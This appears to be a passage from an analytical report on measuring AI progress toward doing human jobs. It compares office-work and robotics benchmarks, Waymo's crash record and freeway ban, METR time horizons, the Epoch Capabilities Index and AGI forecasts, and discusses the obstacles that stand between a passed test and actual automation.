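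GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons, but it passed only 24 percent of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam and 6.25 percent of the projects in the RLI. Most of this gap must come from differences between the tests. Different scaffolds can explain only a little of it, because GPT-5.5 scored between 19 and 24 percent on Agents' Last Exam with all five scaffolds that Sun and colleagues compared.

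The projects in the RLI are longer than GDPval's tasks, but length is probably not the main reason agents do worse on them. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models did no worse on RLI projects that had taken people longer. An agent may finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly. Length may matter more in office work, since the first models OpenAI tested on GDPval won less often on longer tasks.

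File type better explains the low RLI scores. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, slides and spreadsheets, which a model can create by writing text or code. Many RLI projects require video, architectural drawings or 3D models, and the agent must check the result visually and adjust it in specialised software. The agents' early successes fit this explanation, since a single call to an image generator can produce a logo but not a ring design that a jeweller could work from.

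The main difficulty at Epoch seems to be context. File types don't explain the results there, because much of the work consists of charts, code and text. A GDPval request usually comes with instructions on what to do and which files to use, but an Epoch employee has to work out from past examples what a good chart looks like, and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. Context matters less in the RLI, because each project includes a complete brief and all the necessary files.

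Results also depend heavily on how the work is scored. In a GDPval comparison, a model can make up for a weak section with a strong one, and it can win with a flawed report if the professional's report has worse flaws. Agents' Last Exam requires full marks for a pass, so GPT-5.5 passed only 38 percent of the Near-Term tasks despite an average score of 65 percent. In another test of office work, Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3 percent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

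Suppose a project has five parts, a client will reject it if any part is bad, and an agent's errors on the parts are independent. An agent that gets each part right 80 percent of the time will complete about 33 percent of such projects. At 95 percent per part, it will complete about 77 percent. Pass-or-fail scores on whole projects can therefore stay low while agents become quite good at the parts, and then rise quickly.

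Another difference is that GDPval's graders compared two unlabelled deliverables, while the RLI's graders know which one is the freelancer's reference work. This may make the RLI's graders stricter about departures from the reference, even those the client would not mind. Giving some of the projects to a second freelancer and grading the results the same way would show how strict they are. If second freelancers passed only 70 percent of the time, Fable 5's 15.8 percent should be compared with 70 percent rather than 100.

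## Testing physical work

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's 11 tasks test work that a person can do at a computer. Most other tests of paid work do too, so they leave out the jobs of roofer's helper, dishwasher and cleaner on Nilsson's list.

The list includes eight mainly physical occupations. It also includes security guards, tour guides and retail salespeople, who have to be present in person. Together, these occupations make up half the list. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational figures for 2023, food service, cleaning, farming, construction, repair, production and transport employed roughly a third of US workers. The estimate is rough because these groups include some supervisors and leave out home health aides. Physical jobs account for a smaller share of pay, since most pay less than average.

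Factories have used robots for decades, but Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots follow a fixed script or have a person controlling them remotely. A robot scripted to weld one seam can do only that task, in one place. The tests below are for robots that work out their own movements.

### How robot tests work

An examiner gives a robot a task, such as putting a plate in a rack, lets it try several times and counts the successes. Some tests also give partial credit or record how long each attempt takes. Speed matters because a robot that needs ten minutes per plate is too slow for restaurant work.

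Tests on real robots usually include few attempts because someone has to put everything back in place after each one, so a few lucky attempts can distort the result.

Simulated robots avoid this problem because a computer can reset the scene instantly, but a simulation only approximates how objects slip, bend and break. NVIDIA found that its simulated benchmark ranked robot-control systems in much the same order as RoboArena, which tests them on real robots. But a simulation, like the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, can rank systems well and still get their success rates wrong.

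A robot's result also depends on how familiar it is with the task and the room. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, developers often teach a robot a task by having a person operate it remotely hundreds of times, then training a model on the recordings. If the robot then succeeds in the same room, that is weak evidence that it would succeed in other rooms. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost any surface until it tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet, which led the company to buy many carpets.

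The choice of tasks can determine which system ranks first. RoboDojo, a benchmark by academics from the University of Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua and elsewhere, has 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of models built specifically for robots. It did very well on tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots points out that a couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model first.

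### Language models controlling a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested nine language models that controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code. The robot was a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants, and loading a dishwasher and a washing machine. Another task was pouring water through a coffee dripper, which is one step of the coffee test.

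Each model first practised a task five times, each time in a different scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tested it in ten new scenes, changing the room, the lighting, the layout and details such as the melody. Each scene began with a fresh copy of the notes, so a model could not learn from one scored attempt to the next. Like Ng's proposed test, this gives the model a chance to learn the work first.

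| Model | Score with partial credit | Full successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the piano task, the abacus task and the task of fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All nine models succeeded every time at walking to a goal without moving any packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, or 35 percent.

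The models did worst on the tasks closest to jobs on Nilsson's list. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, in a separate test with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once although they had information that it was fragile.

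Gripping things was a common problem. Every time a model got the box onto the shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. That works for a box but not for a wine glass or a wet sock.

The models also had help from a separate controller that kept the robot balanced. In tests published in July, Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. The 61 percent therefore measures a language model and a balance controller working together. An employer wouldn't mind, as long as the whole machine does the job.

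The test leaves out most of what makes physical work hard to sustain. The robot does one short task at a time, never wears out and cannot hurt anyone. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, an article from The Economist, notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that working in dusty factories, greasy kitchens or outdoors is harder still. None of the ten tasks is much like the work of a roofer's helper, who carries heavy loads outdoors on a slope.

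Still, scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 46.1 on the same test, 25 points lower.

### Robots on a car production line

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, the model controlled the arms and hands of humanoid robots on production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model kept track of the workflow. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed them. They succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

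This is much stronger evidence of useful work than playing a toy piano, but the 96 percent figure is hard to interpret. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long a task took or how fast the line was running. A robot would score 96 percent if it succeeded 24 times out of 25 or 960 times out of 1,000, but the second result would give a factory manager a much more reliable estimate of its success rate.

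Even if the 96 percent is exact, it may be too low for a production line. If it applies to each bracket and a robot moves one every 30 seconds, the robot makes about five mistakes an hour. It would fill a container of ten brackets correctly only 66 percent of the time, assuming mistakes are independent. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said the last 4 percent would be difficult to eliminate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different tasks. For Nilsson's purposes, a robot needs both, because a person hired to sort brackets does it reliably and could sweep the floor an hour later.

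Sweeping is still a problem for robots. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates that DeepMind reported in July for the previous version of its model. A robot with five-fingered hands succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent at screwing one in, 44 percent at tying a rubbish bag, and 32 percent at a dustpan task. A different robot with simple two-fingered grippers succeeded about 90 percent of the time on precise insertion tasks. Google says the November model raised success rates by 30 to 100 percent, depending on the task. Even if the dustpan rate doubled, the robot would still fail more than a third of the time.

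### Time and cost on real robots

RoboDojo also has a version on real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of its hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of tokens, or roughly three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. A person paid $20 an hour costs $1 for three minutes, and an employer would have to pay for the robot as well as the tokens.

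Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found that its index of robot skill rose much faster from September to November than in the previous year. If that pace continues for another year, Playground expects the best system to complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks at $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter of them. The faster projection relies heavily on two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which together raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days. Such a jump shows that progress can be sudden, but it is a poor basis for predicting the next year.

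Costs can also fall without a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the robotics group Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, at an average cost of $164 per attempt. With software that let it send several commands at once and adjust the robot's speed, it succeeded in all ten at $13 per attempt, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The cost per success fell from about $329 to $13. This is a larger effect than office scaffolds usually have, and a robot's score reflects the software around it as much as the model.

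The Economist's article reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. This supports Nilsson's premise that the machines are getting cheaper, but a restaurant would save money only if the robot could do work such as loading a dishwasher.

### Driving, an occupation tested on the road

Driving has by far the most evidence of any physical occupation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with no driver, so its cars have been tested on the actual job, over hundreds of millions of miles.

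In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes across 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, or about 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

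Waymo produced this comparison itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That difference is too large to be chance, but the average may hide differences between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin is an exception.

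On November 11, California nevertheless banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone six days earlier, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but kept driving passengers on city streets.

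Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Yet AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo recorded eleven incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other trouble with unusual conditions, including flooded streets, a power cut and school buses with their stop arms out.

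Both the crash record and the ban make sense, because an average gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 100,000 miles and drives into it every time, and one in 20 of these mistakes causes a crash. That adds 0.5 crashes per million miles. If the rest of its driving causes 0.78 crashes per million miles, its total is 1.28, the rate in the insurers' study. That is still 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers.

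Crash figures can also miss a failure completely. Waymo says that none of its closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't add to its crash rate, but they still matter to the people repairing the road. A taxi company would be right to take a human driver off the freeway for repeatedly driving into work zones, even if the driver had never crashed.

A person gets a driving licence after far less testing. In most US states, the applicant answers questions about traffic rules, takes an eye test and drives for a short time with an examiner. If a situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, a ten-mile road test has a one in 10,000 chance of including it. The test works fairly well for people because the examiner can take for granted abilities that nearly all applicants have. Davis criticises making the same assumption when human exams are given to machines.

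Road tests leave out things that examiners assume every applicant knows, and one of Waymo's crashes shows that a self-driving car can get these wrong. In May, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Few examiners would think to check whether an applicant knows that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight.

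Waymo has since updated the software, and the recall for this fault covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one car, a software fault affects every car that runs the same version. But once engineers find a fix, every car can have it within weeks, while each new human driver has to learn the same lesson separately.

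## From test scores to a measure of progress

Nilsson's measure is a single fraction, but the tests give win rates, pass rates, ratings and crash rates, each for one kind of work. To combine them, someone has to decide how much weight each job gets and how much of a job a machine must be able to do for the job to count. The same results give very different fractions depending on those decisions.

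### One set of results, five fractions

Take an economy with three occupations of ten tasks each:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Tasks the machine passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million | 8 of 10 |
| Engineers | 50 | $150,000 | $7.5 million | 5 of 10 |
| Cleaners | 200 | $30,000 | $6 million | 1 of 10 |

The fraction of work that the machine can do depends on the rule:

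| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of tasks, counting each occupation equally | 47% |
| Average share of tasks, weighted by workers | 36% |
| Average share of tasks, weighted by pay | 45% |
| Share of workers in occupations with at least 8 tasks passed | 29% |
| Share of workers in occupations with all 10 tasks passed | 0% |

Weighting by pay gives a higher figure than weighting by workers because the engineers are a seventh of the workforce but earn 41 percent of the pay. Weighting by pay is better for estimating how much labour cost a machine could replace, while weighting by workers is better for estimating how many people it could affect.

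The first three rules give credit for parts of jobs, so a score of 36 percent doesn't mean that the machine could replace 36 percent of the workers. The last two are closer to Nilsson's wording, which is about whole jobs, but they can miss a lot of progress. If the next machine passes one more task in every occupation, the average weighted by workers rises from 36 to 46 percent, while the share of workers in occupations with at least 8 tasks passed stays at 29 percent. That share then jumps by 57 points when a later machine passes only one more task, its eighth in cleaning.

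All five rules also count the tasks within an occupation equally. If the machine can do eight of a clerk's ten tasks, but the two it fails take up half of the clerk's week, it can do 50 percent of the clerk's work, not 80 percent.

### Reliability over many steps

An agent may do the same task correctly on one attempt and badly on the next, so "passed" needs a definition too. Small error rates matter most in long projects. If a project has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, the chance of success is

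0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

assuming that mistakes on different steps are independent. At 99.9 percent per step the chance is about 90 percent, and at 95 percent it is less than 1 percent.

With a 1 percent error rate per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that to 138. An agent that seems only slightly better at single steps can therefore take on much longer projects.

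In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine projects out of ten but gets 10 percent of the steps wrong on the tenth, perhaps because it involves unfamiliar software. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it completes 90 percent of its projects instead of 37 percent. Correcting mistakes can help just as much. An agent that gets 1 percent of steps wrong but fixes nine out of ten mistakes in time also completes about 90 percent of its projects.

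Results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provide good evidence of clustering. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every attempt, it would have got the same result all six times on only about 3 percent of the tasks. Trying again is therefore useful mainly on the third with mixed results.

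### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR uses results like these to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
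2. An agent attempts each task several times, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. The table below shows the horizons up to February 2026, taken from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR published new estimates in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty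 and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that these put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
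| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50 percent success is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the results look less dramatic at 80 percent and that nobody has them for 95 or 99 percent. METR's original horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Extending the same curve to 99 percent would give a horizon of about half a minute.

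METR answers that measuring 99 percent reliability would require many more tasks, all of them very short. It also expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the trends at 50 and 80 percent are. If so, models would reach a given task length later under a stricter standard, but the length would double about as fast. Assuming a doubling time of four months and a curve of the same shape, models would do with 80 percent reliability what GPT-5 did with 50 percent about ten months after GPT-5, and with 99 percent about two years and eight months after it. That is a long delay for an employer who needs reliable work, but much shorter than one might expect from the difference between two hours and half a minute.

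### When human time is a poor guide

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic, partly because few penalise mistakes and none involves working with other agents. Witkin also says METR's sample of people is biased and too small.

METR times people who have little background on the task, like a new hire or freelancer, so they probably take longer than someone who knows the project. If they always take three times as long, every horizon is three times too high, but the doubling time is correct. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. This is harder to rule out because METR has few measured times for long tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of 31 long tasks, and Faisal reports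 that most human times in the November set are estimates.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

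A 50 percent time horizon can't be defined on the Remote Labor Index, because the Center for AI Safety found that newer models did no worse on longer projects. If an agent completes 16 percent of projects whether they take a person two hours or fifty, its success rate does not reach 50 percent at any length.

Even within software, success depends heavily on the kind of work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates that OpenAI published for the tasks its researchers give to agents. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25 percent at writing code for running models.

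On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46 percent of the time, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35 percent of the time, up from 13 percent. A curve like METR's, fitted to these figures, gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. The horizon is growing rapidly but is still far shorter than a work week.

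Naam, an author and investor, makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimates horizons of 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes for work inside Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The growth comparison is less certain because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

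METR has begun testing work that a program can't check. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have made some progress on such work, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

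### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks without using human time. Epoch AI gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, then looks for the values that best fit the scores in

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a higher steepness, the score rises faster as ability increases. The table shows the formula's predictions for two invented benchmarks, both with a steepness of 0.2.

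| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark (difficulty 140) | Score on the harder benchmark (difficulty 165) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 5% |
| 160 | 98% | 27% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 73% |

Epoch AI can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. For example, an old model may have a score only on an easier benchmark and a new model only on a harder one. As long as some other models have scores on both, Epoch AI can estimate how the two benchmarks differ in difficulty and place every model on one scale.

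In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer choosing between them would do better to go by the software engineering scores than by the overall index.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained about 14 points a year since the end of 2024. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. At that rate, horizons would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's trend.

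Progress may be even faster inside the companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

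In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to all such trends. A rise from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 30 to 31, but a rise from 150 to 151 on an AI scale may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 161. The scales can show which model is better, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, whether AI progress is "exponential" depends partly on the choice of scale. The larger problem for the employment test is that no one knows which ECI score corresponds to being able to do a paralegal's job.

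### What saturation does to a trend

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In the table of invented benchmarks, the model's ability rises by the same amount each time, but its score on the easier benchmark rises by 10 points and then by less than 2. Someone who looked only at that benchmark would conclude that progress was ending.

Scores on real benchmarks are approaching the maximum in this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. But a score can depend on the software used with the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves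 the model's reasoning between requests.

A time horizon has no maximum, so when a test saturates, the estimate becomes uncertain instead of levelling off. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours. The new model's horizon might have been anywhere from slightly shorter than that to about eleven times as long, so the apparent doubling in two months was weak evidence of acceleration.

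Results from a saturated test also depend more on the statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20 percent, and those of earlier models changed less. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks in November extended the range, but the trend now combines two sets of tasks.

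### The same future at different thresholds

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Others put comparable milestones decades away, and much of the disagreement arises because people are counting different things.

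In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, Digg reported. Legg uses the term for an agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, about a much harder milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its April and May poll, published in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates assume that the milestone comes this century.

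These forecasts are consistent. An AI could match a typical person at most mental tasks and still be worse than nearly every actuary at actuarial work. The second milestone also comes later because it covers every occupation, so the last one determines the date. If AI outperformed the best professionals in 99 of 100 occupations by 2030 and in the last one by 2050, it would reach the milestone in 2050.

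Neither milestone matches Nilsson's. One ordinary person can do only a small fraction of all jobs, so an AI could qualify as Minimal AGI with a low score on the employment test, unless it could also learn new jobs quickly. The experts' milestone demands more than the acceptable work Nilsson asked for, but it leaves out physical jobs, so an AI that met it could still be unable to do about half the jobs on his list.

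The people and the dates differ too. Legg helps run a company that is trying to build AGI, and the experts answered before the wave of AI results in mathematics that summer and autumn. The 2017 survey of AI researchers is better evidence of how much wording alone matters. Its median forecast was about 45 years for machines that outperform people at every task, but about 120 years for automating every job. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so most of that gap must come from how the researchers understood the questions.

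### Checking earlier extrapolations

Forecasts of the time horizon are easier to check because they give a number and a date. METR published its first results in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, 59 minutes. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported two possible trends, a doubling every seven months since 2019 and a doubling every three months in 2024.

GPT-6 Astra came out about 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The seven-month trend predicts a horizon of 6.5 hours for that date, and the three-month trend predicts 79 hours. The reported horizon was a work week, or about 40 hours, which is about six times the seven-month prediction and half the three-month one. The seven-month trend was less accurate, even though it was based on more data.

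METR had also extrapolated to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours, and expected models to reach them between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon of 40 hours is only about two doublings short of that length. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach it in the spring of 2027.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a more recent forecast, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Its median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's result is at the upper end of the range. The forecaster had raised the median from just under 20 hours to allow for faster progress, but not by enough.

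## What test scores show about actual automation

GPT-6 Astra completes about half of METR's software tasks that take a person a week, yet software companies still employ programmers. After an agent passes a test, an employer has to take several more steps before a person stops doing the job, and any of these steps can delay or prevent automation.

### From a passed test to a lost job

Suppose an agent has passed a test in which it wrote a medical chronology for an injury case from records supplied in a tidy folder. A law firm that wants to use the agent has to give it the client's confidential records, which may be in emails, paper files and the firm's own database.

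The firm also has to connect the agent to its software. Agents often reach other programs through connectors, which turn an agent's requests into commands those programs accept. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) found that the connectors they examined covered at most 33 percent of the workplace software listed in O\*NET. An agent can try to operate the other programs through their on-screen interfaces, but that went badly when Ho asked one to move an article between websites.

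Someone then has to pay for review, and someone has to take legal responsibility. Court reporters, who transcribe legal proceedings, rank among the five occupations most exposed to AI on some measures. But in most jurisdictions a person must still certify each transcript (Richmond 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*). Such a rule protects the occupation more than the number of jobs in it, since one person might certify many machine-written transcripts.

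Customers may also refuse to deal with AI. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do nearly everything a remote customer service representative does, but many callers still prefer a person. Finally, making work cheaper can increase demand for it. If chronologies cost very little, lawyers might order them for small cases that used to go without them, and the firm might need as many paralegals as before.

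Better models will remove some of these obstacles. A more reliable agent needs less review, and one that handles unfamiliar software well needs fewer connectors, but the legal requirements would remain.

### Why scores have outrun economic effects

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI give three reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones, not with people. They often choose tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

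*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier Epoch article on the history of benchmarks. In 2016, researchers working on language models did not expect the models to do economically useful work, so they may have deliberately built cheap, simple substitutes for real tasks.

These reasons fit a test such as FrontierMath much better than they fit GDPval. In GDPval, people compare the models' work with professionals' work, and the best model was already close to parity at launch, before developers could tune models to the public tasks. The small economic effect of models that do well on GDPval must therefore have other causes, such as the steps an employer has to take afterwards.

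Hong and colleagues also suggest that partial success has little value. The leading models met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. On this view, a firm gains little from a model until the model's work meets the firm's standard, and then the firm hands over the task. The economic effects would come late and then spread quickly from task to task.

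One way to include the missing steps is to let an agent run a real business. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes Andon Café, which an AI agent owns and operates. The agent has to deal with whatever happens there, including events no test designer would have thought of. But it is only one café, and researchers can't give another model the same customers on the same days.

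### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

Richmond, an economist at OpenAI, tried to include some of these obstacles in a map of 921 occupations, which cover 99.7 percent of US employment. Earlier studies mostly measured exposure, the share of an occupation's working time that goes to tasks language models could affect. The framework asks four questions:

1. Can AI do a meaningful share of the work?
2. If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to absorb the gain in productivity?
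3. Is a person still central to the remaining tasks?
4. Are people already using AI for this work?

Jobs fall into four groups based on the answers to the first three questions. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

| Group | Typical features | Share of jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | High exposure, little need for a person, too little extra demand | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
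| Will reorganise | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little extra demand | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Grow with AI | High exposure, enough extra demand | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | No clear pressure in one direction | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

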